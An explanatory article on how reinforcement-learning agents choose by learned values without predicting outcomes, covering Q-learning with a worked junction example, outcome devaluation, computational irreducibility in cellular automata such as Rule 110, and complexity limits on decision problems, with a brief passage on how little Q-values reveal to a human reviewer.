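# Choosing by learned value instead of predicting consequences: limits and human review

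## How can an agent choose well without predicting what will happen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. The agent tries actions without being told which is correct, and over many trials it shifts towards those that bring more reward. Whatever it acts on is called its environment. Such agents have learned to play backgammon, Go and Atari video games about as well as expert human players or better, and engineers use the same methods to control robots.

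Many reinforcement-learning agents choose actions without predicting what will happen. They look up a score for each available action, or compute the scores in a single pass through a neural network, and take the action with the highest score. Other agents plan ahead, like a chess player who pictures the reply to a move, then the answer to that reply, and judges the resulting position. Agents that only compare scores don't produce a description of the future, but their choices can still be very good, and under known mathematical conditions they converge on the best possible ones.

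### States, rewards and values

A state is the situation as the agent registers it, such as the position on a board or the readings of a robot's sensors. An action is one of the options available in that state. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Theorists usually assume that the reward and the new state depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps chance, not on anything that happened earlier. An environment with this property is called a Markov decision process.

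The agent aims for a large return, which is the total reward that follows a choice. Most formulations discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and about 3.5 if it is ten steps away.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state. The true value of a state under a policy is the expected return if the agent starts there and follows the policy. An action value, or Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes a particular action in a state and follows the policy from then on. Agents rarely have the true values, so they rely on a learned estimate of them. Here, "value function" means that estimate.

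The value of a state equals the reward that the agent expects on the next step plus the discounted value it expects from the state it reaches. Each value therefore depends on others, but the values have a definite solution, and standard methods can compute it from the probability of every transition and the size of every reward. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) considers an agent that starts without those probabilities and rewards. The paper points out that an agent that has learned the action values of the best policy need only take the action with the largest one. It doesn't have to predict what will follow, because the values already account for expected future rewards.

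### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his doctoral thesis of 1989, estimates those best-policy action values from experience. The agent starts with a table that has an entry for every pair of state and action, often all zeros. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

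The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted score of the best action in the new state, according to the current table. "Max" means the largest entry among the actions a′ available in that state. The error is the target minus the old entry. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects. At 0.5, the entry moves halfway to the target.

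The target is partly a guess, because Q(s′, a′) comes from the same unfinished table. Learning one estimate from the next in this way is called bootstrapping. The agent could instead wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards it received, and move the entry towards that sum. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn after every step, but early errors spread from one entry to another.

Because of the "max", the agent scores the new state by the best action there, whatever it does next. It can therefore learn the values of the best policy while behaving differently, for example by trying actions at random. But the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If ten actions are all worth zero and the table's estimate of each is slightly off in a random direction, the largest estimate will probably be positive, and the agent will overrate the state.

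The formula contains no probabilities. The agent applies the update after reaching s′, so it does not need to know the chance of getting there. Likely outcomes occur more often and therefore change the entry more often. Over many updates, this averages the outcomes according to their likelihood, as a forecaster would do with explicit probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. North leads to a place B, where a box holds a prize of 10 with probability 0.7 and is otherwise empty. South leads to C, where a box always holds 6. Walking earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. Opening the box is worth 7 on average at B and 6 at C. The junction is one step earlier, so the true values there are 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 for north and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for south.

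A Q-learning agent starts with none of these figures. Suppose its learning rate is 0.5 and every entry in its table is zero. On its first trip north, the entry for "north" stays at zero because the walk brings no reward and B's entry is still zero. The agent then opens the box and wins, so B's entry moves halfway from 0 to 10, reaching 5. On the second trip, the target for "north" is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the entry moves halfway there, to 2.25. In the same way, the first trip south raises C's entry to 3, and the second raises the entry for "south" to 1.35.

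On its next visit, the agent compares 2.25 with 1.35 and walks north without representing B or the prize. The table has a row for B, which the agent will use once it gets there, but no entry links "north at the junction" to B or records a box or odds of 0.7. Anyone can confirm this by reading the table. If a neural network replaced the table, its weights might hold such a link, and checking for it would take more than simple inspection.

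The agent got the order right partly by luck. If the first box at B had been empty, "north" would still be zero after the second walk, and an agent that always took the higher number would have chosen south from then on. To avoid this, learning agents explore by sometimes choosing actions that currently look worse. The fixed learning rate can also lead the agent to choose wrongly. If the agent starts with the correct values, 7 at B and 6.3 for "north", one empty box cuts B's entry to 3.5, and the next walk lowers "north" to 4.725. The agent then turns south because of a single unlucky draw.

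Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the true best-policy values, with probability 1, under conditions that exclude both failures. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets this condition, while a constant 0.5 does not. The proof also assumes a table with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ states, far too many to list or visit, so practical systems use a neural network that applies what it learned in one state to similar ones. The theorem does not cover those systems, and their success is an empirical finding. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that the method may fail to converge correctly without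 a table.

Watkins and Dayan's proof also shows what a half-learned number such as 2.25 stands for. At any moment, each entry in the Q-table is exactly the best value attainable in a card game built from the agent's experience so far. Each card records one step of that experience (state, action, reward, next state), and the newest card is on top. To take an action in some state, the player searches down from the top for a card that matches, then tosses a coin whose chance of heads equals the learning rate used on that step. On heads, the player collects the reward written on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with only the older cards beneath. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom of the deck collects the starting value.

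At the junction, the newest "north" card comes up heads half the time and leads to B, where rewards are discounted by 0.9. There, the card for the winning box comes up heads half the time and gives a reward of 10. Every other path through the deck gives no reward, so the value of going north is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.25. This value is exact for the game built from the agent's past, but it approaches the real-world value only as the deck grows and the game's odds approach the real ones.

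### What "model-free" does and does not settle

In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) sort reinforcement learning methods by what the agent approximates. A value-based agent, such as one using Q-learning, approximates the best action values. A policy-based agent approximates the best policy directly, adjusting it towards whatever has earned more reward. A model-based agent approximates the environment, including which state follows each action and what reward comes with it. The part that predicts the next state is a world model. Value-based and policy-based methods are both model-free because neither requires the agent to learn a world model.

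All three agents walk north at the junction, but they would store different things. The value-based agent stores the values 6.3 and 5.4. The policy-based agent might store "go north 98 times in 100", with no estimate of how good north is. The model-based agent stores that north leads to B, that B gives a reward of 10 seven times in ten, and so on, and it multiplies these out when it has to choose.

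The distinction between value-based and model-based agents is not sharp. Watkins and Dayan note that an agent which remembers its past steps can repeat the update on them. If it replays them without limit, its values become those that a model-based agent would compute from the same sample of experience. Many modern value-based systems store and replay past steps, though within limits.

People often confuse two properties because of the term "model-free". The first is that the agent learned without a world model. The second is that it chooses without look-ahead (or search), which means working through possible future steps before acting. The Q-learning agent at the junction has both properties, but an agent can have either one without the other.

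An agent may use a model throughout training, simulating steps to improve its table of learned values, and then choose actions using the table alone. Similarly, some chess networks play without search after learning from the evaluations of a program that does search. Other agents learn values without learning a predictive model, but look ahead when they act. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned its values from games against itself, using a bootstrapping method close to Q-learning. It never learned to predict the next state because it was given the rules and the odds of the dice, but during play it used them to look a few steps ahead, and it played better the deeper it searched. Programs also commonly combine the two approaches by searching part of the way and using learned values to score the positions where they stop.

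Whether learned values replace prediction has to be asked separately about training and about the moment of choice. An agent that learned without a model may still look ahead when it chooses. The skill of an agent that never looks ahead may come from a great deal of prediction that another system did earlier.

### Amortization

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes settings in which a system must repeatedly solve similar problems. It defines amortized methods as those that learn to predict the solutions by exploiting what the problems have in common. According to the tutorial, these methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than conventional solvers, and reinforcement learning is among the fields that rely on them.

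An agent with ten actions available at each step has to consider a million sequences to look six steps ahead, and ten million to look seven. If it has learned a score for each action, it only has to compare ten numbers, however far in the future the rewards reflected in those scores lie. The agent does the computation once, during training, and uses the results at every later choice.

In the clearest cases of amortization, a slow procedure solves many instances of a problem and a network learns to imitate its answers. Q-learning does this without search, by repeatedly applying the "max" in its update until each entry includes the value of choosing the best action at every later step. Both methods give the agent an approximate answer immediately, but that answer reflects the problems that came up in training and doesn't account for later changes.

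### When the prize disappears

Suppose we permanently remove the prize after the agent is fully trained, when its value for B is 7 and its values at the junction are 6.3 for "north" and 5.4 for "south". Removing the prize does not change the entry for "north", so the agent still walks north. The update on the way uses B's old value of 7 and leaves "north" at 6.3. The agent then finds an empty box, and B's entry drops to 3.5. Back at the junction, "north" still has the higher value, so the agent walks north again. The update on this second walk uses B's lower value and reduces "north" to 4.725. That is below 5.4, so the agent goes south on its third visit.

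Showing the agent the empty box directly does not help much. If it is placed at B ten times without walking there from the junction, B's entry falls almost to zero, but "north" stays at 6.3. In the card game, this happens because the newest card for "north" leads to B with only *older* cards left in play, which excludes the newer cards that record the empty boxes. On a longer road, the change takes more trips to reach the junction, because each trip passes it back by only one state. Replaying old steps from memory would spread the change faster, but only if the agent is still learning, and many deployed systems no longer learn.

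The model-based agent changes one item in its store, the payoff at B, recomputes, and goes south on its next visit.

Psychologists have long used this contrast to study how animals choose, in experiments on what they call outcome devaluation. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) connected those experiments with reinforcement learning. In a typical experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters make the pellet less appealing by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. They then offer the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that chooses by thinking of the pellet should press less, while a rat that acts on a stored value should keep pressing,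 because that value is, in the paper's words, "divorced from the outcomes themselves".

Rats do both, depending on how long they have trained. In a 1982 experiment by C. D. Adams, which Daw and colleagues draw on, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed much less after the devaluation, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as before. Long training does not always have this effect. Rats that had learned two actions for two different rewards stayed sensitive to devaluation even after extensive practice, as did rats after experimenters damaged the dopamine supply to one region of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that researchers associate with habit.

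Daw and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that the brain has two controllers. One searches ahead through a tree of possible outcomes, the other looks up stored values, and the one with the less uncertain estimate of an action's value makes the choice. Search does better early on because each new experience immediately affects its estimate for every state, whereas bootstrapping spreads that information to the stored values slowly. Stored values do better later in a simple, stable task because each step of search adds error and a look-up adds hardly any. Daw and colleagues' simulations reproduce the main experimental results, but the fit is qualitative and depends on an assumed amount of noise per step of search and on a strict separation between the two controllers, which they call a simplification.

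The theory remains a hypothesis about rats. Stored values can go stale whether or not it is correct, because that follows from the update rule alone. The theory is also a useful reminder that look-ahead is not always better than using stored values, since the model it relies on can be wrong. For example, an agent that mistakenly believed the odds at B were one half would compute a value of 4.5 for north and walk south, even if it carried out the look-ahead correctly.

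The junction is small enough that anyone can work out the right answer by hand, but in harder environments nobody can. Some processes seem to be computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can forecast their outcome with much less computation than running them step by step. An agent that chooses by learned value makes no forecast when it chooses. It may therefore avoid the limits on prediction, or those limits may reappear in the computation needed for training or in the quality of the learned value.

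A human reviewer must approve, reject or correct what the agent has chosen. A model-based agent could at least show the reviewer that it expects to reach B and find a prize there, while the value-based agent has only its learned values, 6.3 and 5.4, to show. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call the Q-value "a bottleneck on the information exposed" because it measures how good an action is without recording how or why. They propose that agents also learn a belief map, which records the expected future states behind each value.

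## What does computational irreducibility rule out?

The junction was easy to predict because a few multiplications covered everything that could happen there. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computationally irreducible processes, which allow no such calculation. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he suggests that these processes are common in nature, even among systems with simple rules. His standard examples are cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that all change together according to one fixed rule.

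### A row of cells

Take a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, so a rule is a list of eight answers, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. People call them the elementary rules and number them by reading the eight answers as a binary number. In Rule 110, the answers are 01101110, which is 110 in binary:

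| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From a single 1 in a row of zeros, the first five steps are:

```
start    0 0 0 0 0 1
step 1   0 0 0 0 1 1
step 2   0 0 0 1 1 1
step 3   0 0 1 1 0 1
step 4   0 1 1 1 1 1
step 5   1 1 0 0 0 1
```

The value of one cell after t steps depends on three cells one step earlier, five cells two steps earlier, and so on back to 2t + 1 cells in the starting row. Filling in this triangle takes t² updates on a machine that does one at a time, or a million for t = 1,000. A machine with enough processors can update a whole row at once, so it needs only 1,000 rounds. Griffeath and Moore, in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, give the general version for a grid of d dimensions, where the time grows as tᵈ⁺¹ on a serial machine and as t on a parallel one.

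Some rules make nearly all of this work unnecessary. Under Rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. A run of 5,000 ones surrounded by zeros therefore loses one cell at each end per step, so we know it will be 3,000 cells long after 1,000 steps without computing the rows in between. According to Wolfram's 1985 paper, the work needed to find the state after t steps grows with the number of digits in t for the simplest rules, but with t itself for an irreducible rule.

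Nobody knows a formula like this for Rule 110. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram defines an irreducible system as one that nobody can predict without going through "almost as many steps" as the system itself. He distinguishes this from chaos, where forecasts fail because small errors in the measured starting state grow. A person predicting Rule 110 can know the rule and starting row exactly and still have to work through the steps.

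### Why a cleverer predictor would not help

Wolfram's argument starts from the fact that prediction is itself a computation, which a physical system has to carry out. A predictor can jump ahead of a process only if its computations are more sophisticated than the process's. This is possible for an idealised planet, because a formula gives its position at any date. But some processes can act as universal computers, which means that, given a suitable starting state, they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A machine that could outrun such a process in every case would have to outrun computers in general, including itself, which is impossible.

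A standard argument in computer science supports that last step. Suppose a forecasting program could work out any program's output in far fewer steps than the program takes to run. A programmer could then write a program that uses the forecaster to predict its own output and then outputs the opposite. The forecast would be wrong, so every forecaster must fail on some program. The argument doesn't show how often a forecaster fails, or whether it fails on anything people care about.

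Wolfram's claim covers many more processes than anyone has shown to be universal. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds, roughly, that almost every process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations of the same sophistication. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he applied the principle to people and trained neural networks. He argued that both have to compute their predictions, and neither can perform more sophisticated computations than the system it is predicting, so neither can systematically jump ahead of it.

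The principle is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. In 1985, Wolfram conceded that the known ways of building universal computers out of colliding spheres or chemical reactions were "arcane", and that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only there. He thought hard problems were common, since scientists can study many systems only by simulation or exhaustive search. This is suggestive, but those systems may have shortcuts that nobody has found.

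The claim is also about the number of steps, so it doesn't limit how fast a machine can run them. A laptop can run a thousand steps of Rule 110 long before a slow mechanical version finishes. Someone with the exact rule, the exact starting state and faster hardware can therefore know the outcome of an irreducible process in advance. People trying to predict the real world very often have none of the three.

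### Proofs and assumptions

"Much less work" is too vague for a theorem. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, has exact concepts close to Wolfram's.

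The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Predicting one cell of Rule 110 t steps ahead is in P, and so easy by this standard, because the input is 2t + 1 cells and the triangle takes t² updates. The question here is whether many processors working together could solve it in far fewer than t rounds.

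Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make this precise with circuits in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so depth measures how many operations have to happen one after another. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits can solve it with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. For a million cells, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20 and its square is about 400. If no such circuits exist, the problem is inherently serial. Constant-depth circuits are even more restricted, because their depth doesn't grow with the input.

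A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and a computer with very little working memory can translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give a fast parallel method for everything in P. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Researchers already knew that the rule was universal, but in earlier constructions it could take exponentially longer than the computer it imitated, so they could conclude little from its universality about problems of ordinary size. Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with only a polynomial slowdown.

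This proof implies that Rule 110 is inherently serial if P contains at least one inherently serial problem. Most complexity theorists believe it does, but nobody has proved it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their division between serial and parallel problems would fail if P contained none.

Even with the assumption, the result is weaker than Wolfram's claim. It rules out a method that always reduces the number of parallel rounds to a power of the logarithm of t. A method that needed only the square root of t rounds, and so predicted a million steps in about a thousand rounds, would be consistent with what Neary and Woods proved. Liu and colleagues write that Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, but P-completeness does not imply this.

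Small shortcuts exist. A programmer can work out in advance what the middle N cells of every possible stretch of 3N cells will become after N steps, and store the answers in a table. With N = 10, the table has 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, and each look-up covers ten steps. This is a simple form of amortization, but the table soon becomes too large to be practical, since covering twenty steps takes 2⁶⁰ entries. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that many patterns can't occur in Rule 110 after its early steps. Leaving those patterns out shrinks the table for N = 21 to about 3% of its full size, but each such reduction is only by a constant factor.

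The theory applies to neural networks because a network with a fixed number of layers behaves like a constant-depth circuit. Liu and colleagues cite proofs of this for the main architectures, including the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. The proofs assume a single pass through the network, limited numerical precision and layers of polynomial width. Under the same unproved assumption about P, no such network can predict Rule 110 correctly for inputs of every size. An exponentially wide network could store the answers, much like the table. Liu and colleagues also prove that choosing actions is computationally hard in some specially constructed decision problems.

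All of these limits concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues say that a parallel method may handle most instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. A theorem about Rule 110 as a whole doesn't show that any particular row is hard, let alone a typical business decision or board game position.

### Asking a coarser question

Wolfram accepts that some aspects of an irreducible process can be predicted. He ended his 1985 paper by allowing that some questions about such systems have simpler answers. In 2024 he wrote that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, meaning aspects that someone can work out with limited effort, and that science mostly concentrates on these. Liu and colleagues mention a similar case in arithmetic. A computer can tell in polynomial time whether a number is prime, but nobody knows a comparably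 fast way to find the factors of a number that isn't.

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for easier questions about cellular automata. They used coarse-graining, which means describing a system by fewer, larger-scale variables and dropping the detail. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, replaced each block with a single value, and looked for a second automaton that could predict those values without access to the original cells. A coarse-graining is valid if, for every starting row a(0) and every number of steps t,

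P( f_A^(T·t) a(0) ) = f_B^t P( a(0) )

Here f_A is one step of the original automaton, f_B is one step of the coarse one, and P is the projection that turns blocks into single values. One coarse step covers T original steps, and in their method T equals N. On the left, someone runs the full automaton and then summarises the result. On the right, someone summarises the starting row and runs only the coarse automaton. If the two sides are always equal, a person who only wants the summary can discard the detail at the start.

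A projection fails if two sets of neighbouring blocks have the same summaries but then produce different ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld had to find working projections by trial. For summaries with two values, there are 14 non-trivial projections for blocks of two cells, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four. Blocks of five have more than four billion, so they stopped this search at four. They also used another search, with more values and larger blocks.

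Israeli and Goldenfeld found a valid coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions that swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspect that more computing power would turn up coarse-grainings for these too. Rules 30, 45 and 106 produce random-looking behaviour but Rule 154 does not, so resistance to their method doesn't match apparent complexity exactly.

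Rule 146 is one of their successes. It gives 1 for the patterns 111, 100 and 001 and 0 for the rest, and its behaviour looks random. They take blocks of three cells and summarise a block as 1 only if all three cells are 1. The coarse automaton then turns out to be Rule 128, the one under which runs of ones shrink. Here is a short row with zeros on either side of it:

```
                 Rule 146               summary
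start     000 111 111 111 010          0 1 1 1 0
step 1    001 011 111 110 001
step 2    010 001 111 101 010
step 3    101 010 111 000 000          0 0 1 0 0
```

Rule 128 turns the first summary into the second in one step, because only the middle value has a 1 on both sides. A second step turns that value to 0 as well. So after six steps of Rule 146, no block in this row will be all ones, and anyone can work this out without computing the six rows.

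The forecast leaves out which of the seven other patterns each block contains. If the last block had started as 000 instead of 010, the summary would be the same. Under Rule 146, a small change like this in the starting row can spread indefinitely through the individual cells, but it never affects the summary.

The summary's usefulness depends on the starting row. In a random row, one block in eight consists of three ones. A block consists of three ones three steps later only if it and both neighbouring blocks did at the start, which has a probability of 1 in 512. After six steps the probability is 1 in 32,768. The coarse automaton's predictions are still exactly right, but for most rows they soon become almost all zeros. Also, nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

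According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, Rule 110 is the only elementary rule with such a proof. They treat irreducibility as equivalent to undecidability, which means that no procedure is guaranteed to answer some questions about the rule's long-run behaviour. They still reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. The reduction works because Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. If 01010 counts as 1 and every other block of five cells counts as 0, the summary is all 0s from the first coarse step onwards. This forecast is exact and holds forever, but Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial, and it's useless to anyone who wants to know what Rule 110 will do.

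Israeli and Goldenfeld then looked for a better example among other universal automata. One designed by Albert and Culik has 14 possible values per cell and a rule table that was left partly unspecified. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with "no change", they could reduce it to a four-value automaton in which every cell keeps its value. The coarse version records three kinds of lasting structure but leaves out the more complicated activity. It is more informative than a row of zeros, but it still predicts only the parts that don't change.

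Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, has the kind of summary people would ask for. With blocks of two cells, the three coarse values correspond to empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, except for some blurring at the edges of a jam. But no one has proved that Rule 184 is irreducible.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, since the large-scale behaviour that interests physicists may be simple even when the detail is not. Their results establish that an irreducible system can have exactly predictable summaries, but not that any of those summaries will be useful. The equation tests only whether a coarse description is consistent with the full one, so even a description that is always 0 passes.

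### A network trained on an automaton

A trained network might find useful regularities that a search through projections would miss. Wolfram tested this in 2024 with a convolutional autoencoder, a type of network often used for images. It had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters. He trained it to predict the bottom half of a pattern from the top half, using 32 million examples of one automaton's evolution, each 64 cells wide. He then gave it new patterns and examined the probabilities it assigned to different continuations.

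The network was mostly right when the automaton's behaviour was simple. For complicated behaviour, it often got the general appearance "vaguely right" but missed the detail, and its errors grew as the prediction went on. More training helped, though Wolfram thought the improvement was levelling off. He also noted sudden drops in the error during training and said he couldn't rule out more.

We would expect this outcome if Wolfram's thesis were true, but it is weak evidence for the thesis. He tried one network on one automaton and shows the results as pictures, without an error rate. The complexity results don't explain the failure either, because they concern inputs that grow without limit and his patterns had a fixed size. Two convolutional layers can compute one step of an elementary rule, so 59 layers could directly simulate more than two dozen steps. A network of that depth might have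 been able to represent a much better predictor than the one training produced.

Wolfram's network also had to answer in one pass. Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. According to the 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues, this matters for problems like Rule 110 because each written step adds another pass through the network, so the amount of serial computation can grow with the problem. With polynomially many steps, a Transformer can in principle solve any problem in P.

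Repetition doesn't always have this effect. Diffusion models also run a network repeatedly, removing noise over many rounds to generate an image. Liu and colleagues prove that even unlimited rounds don't let the model solve inherently serial problems if the underlying network is equivalent to a constant-depth circuit and the output has a fixed size.

A Transformer that uses chain of thought to predict Rule 110 step by step is running the automaton. Wolfram had excluded that option before his test because any system that runs the rule can predict everything, though doing so takes a lot of computation. An agent that scores its actions in a single pass can't add steps when a situation is harder than usual, so it has to rely on regularities it learned in training.

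## Can an action be judged when its outcome has no shortcut?

The results about Rule 110 limit the prediction of a cell's future value, but choosing an action can take less information than predicting its outcome. Suppose a computer will run Rule 110 for a million steps from a random-looking row. Ticket A pays 10 if a particular cell ends as 1, and ticket B pays 5 if that same cell ends as 1. Both pay nothing if it ends as 0. An agent that may take one free ticket should take A, and it can work this out without running any steps.

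### The case for escape

To choose between options, an agent needs only their order. If ticket A is never worth less than ticket B, the agent can choose A even if nobody knows whether A is worth 10 or 0. An agent can be wrong about every value and still choose the best action, as long as it scores that action highest. Many scoring functions produce the same order, and the simplest may be far simpler than the true one.

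Values are also averages over all the futures that might follow, and an average can be easy to predict even when individual outcomes are not. A casino can predict fairly accurately what a roulette wheel will earn in a year without knowing where the ball will land on the next spin. Coarse-graining the automata in the previous section helped in a similar way, since a summary was sometimes predictable when the cells were not.

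Some actions are right whatever happens next. Climbers can tell that it's sensible to rope up before crossing a glacier, even if they don't know where the crevasses are.

Together these make a good case that an agent can choose well in a world it can't predict, but some choices still depend on a prediction. Consider a third ticket, C, which pays 5 for certain. Ticket A is better than C if the cell will be 1 and worse if it will be 0, so choosing correctly between them requires knowing the cell's value. Averaging doesn't help much. The starting row is fixed and the rule involves no chance, so only one future is possible, and A is worth exactly 10 or exactly 0. An agent could estimate the probability that the cell will be 1 from how often similar cells have turned out to be 1. It might do well over many bets, but it would still get some of them wrong.

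The process is the same with or without ticket C. Whether the agent can avoid predicting it depends on the options on offer.

### A choice that needs no forecast

Feng and Zhong construct a decision problem in which the best action is easy to find but its value is hard to compute. They start from the circuit-value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit of logic gates. This problem is P-complete, like predicting Rule 110, so it probably has no fast parallel solution. In their version, an agent evaluates the circuit one node at a time.

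The state consists of the circuit's wiring and a list with one entry per node, which can be 0, 1 or unknown. Every entry starts as unknown. In each step, the agent picks a node. If the node is an input, or a gate whose inputs are already known, the environment fills in its value. Otherwise the entry stays unknown and the step is wasted. The agent has n + 1 steps for a circuit with n nodes, and the reward is 1 if the output node's entry is 1.

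Take a circuit with three nodes, where nodes 1 and 2 are inputs and node 3 is an AND gate that produces the output. If both inputs are 1, a perfect run looks like this:

| Step | List before the step | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ?, ?, ? | compute node 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, ?, ? | compute node 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, ? | compute node 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | any | 1 |

An agent that began with node 3 would waste a step, because that gate's inputs are still unknown, and would run out of time before collecting the reward. If the second input is 0 instead, the list ends as 1, 0, 0 and the agent earns nothing, but no other sequence of actions would have earned more. The rule "compute the lowest-numbered node that is ready" is therefore optimal for all four combinations of inputs, and an agent can follow it without knowing the circuit's output in advance.

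The rule is also easy to compute. A shallow circuit can check all the nodes at once, find those whose inputs are known but whose own value isn't, and pick the lowest-numbered one. Feng and Zhong prove that a circuit with constant depth and a polynomial number of gates can do this, and can compute the environment's rules too. The exact value of the first action is harder to compute because it is 1 if the circuit being evaluated outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, so finding it means solving the circuit-value problem.

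Feng and Zhong's proof has a gap. It assumes the agent is rewarded only once, but under their definition the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step at which the output is 1. If some gates have no effect on the output, an agent that skips them can finish early and collect more reward than one that computes every node. An easy fix is to give the reward only on the last step. The gap doesn't affect the three-node circuit, because its output depends on every node.

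### A good ranking can be a bad forecast

Suppose an agent scores every ready node 0.9 and every other node 0.1. When the circuit outputs 1, these scores rank the actions correctly. When it outputs 0, every action is worth 0, so any choice is optimal. The agent therefore always acts optimally, but its 0.9 carries no information about whether a reward will arrive. Changing the 0.9 to 0.2 or 40 would not change its behaviour.

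Training on actual rewards would push the score towards an average. With random inputs, an AND gate outputs 1 a quarter of the time, so an agent that couldn't tell the four cases apart would settle on about 0.25 for computing node 1 first. The true values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so this score is wrong in every case even though it matches their average. Any network could do better with only three nodes, but one too shallow to evaluate a large circuit would have this problem.

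So a long record of excellent choices isn't evidence that an agent's values are accurate. At least in problems like this one, where the best action doesn't depend on the outcome, an agent can make excellent choices even when its values are completely inaccurate.

### When one option has a known payoff

Feng and Zhong's other main example shows the opposite. It uses 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas such as

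(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or not c or not d)

In 3-SAT, each bracket of a formula contains three variables, any of which may be negated. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. Checking one choice is quick, but n variables allow 2ⁿ choices, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for 300 variables. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that its solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and that a polynomial-time method for finding them would give one for every other problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most theorists believe no such method exists.

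The agent sees a formula and must first choose whether to give up or try. If it gives up, it receives 0.5 at the end whatever else it does. If it tries, it sets the variables one at a time and receives 1 if the finished assignment makes the formula true and 0 if it doesn't. With perfect play after that choice, it receives 1 whenever a solution exists, so trying is the better first move for formulas with a solution and giving up is better for the rest. Finding the best first move is NP-complete, and so is finding its value. The rules are still simple, since a constant-depth circuit can set a variable and check all the brackets. Feng and Zhong compare the agent to a self-driving car that should turn back at once if it can't reach its destination.

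Here, ranking the options is as hard as finding their values. Like ticket C, the guaranteed 0.5 lies between the two possible values of trying, so anyone who ranks the two moves correctly has found out whether the formula has a solution. The same would be true of the circuit problem if the agent could take 0.5 at the start instead of evaluating the circuit. Its best first move would then depend on the circuit's output, and choosing it would be as hard as computing that output.

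Many real decisions include an option whose result is usually fairly predictable, as when a firm turns down a contract or a surgeon decides against operating. Ranking the options without predicting their outcomes is least reliable in these decisions, because it means comparing a largely known result with an uncertain one.

The difficulty remains when outcomes depend partly on chance. Feng and Zhong also describe a version of the 3-SAT problem with random transitions and show that the rules are still much easier to represent than the best policy or its values.

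The 3-SAT problem, however, isn't irreducible in Wolfram's sense, because the result can be worked out almost immediately once the agent's moves are chosen. The hard part is finding good moves among an enormous number of possibilities, and an agent with a perfect world model has to do that too. Liu and colleagues note that the main obstacle in problems like this one is the total amount of computation, more than the need to do it in sequence. The example therefore doesn't show that look-ahead would succeed where learned values fail.

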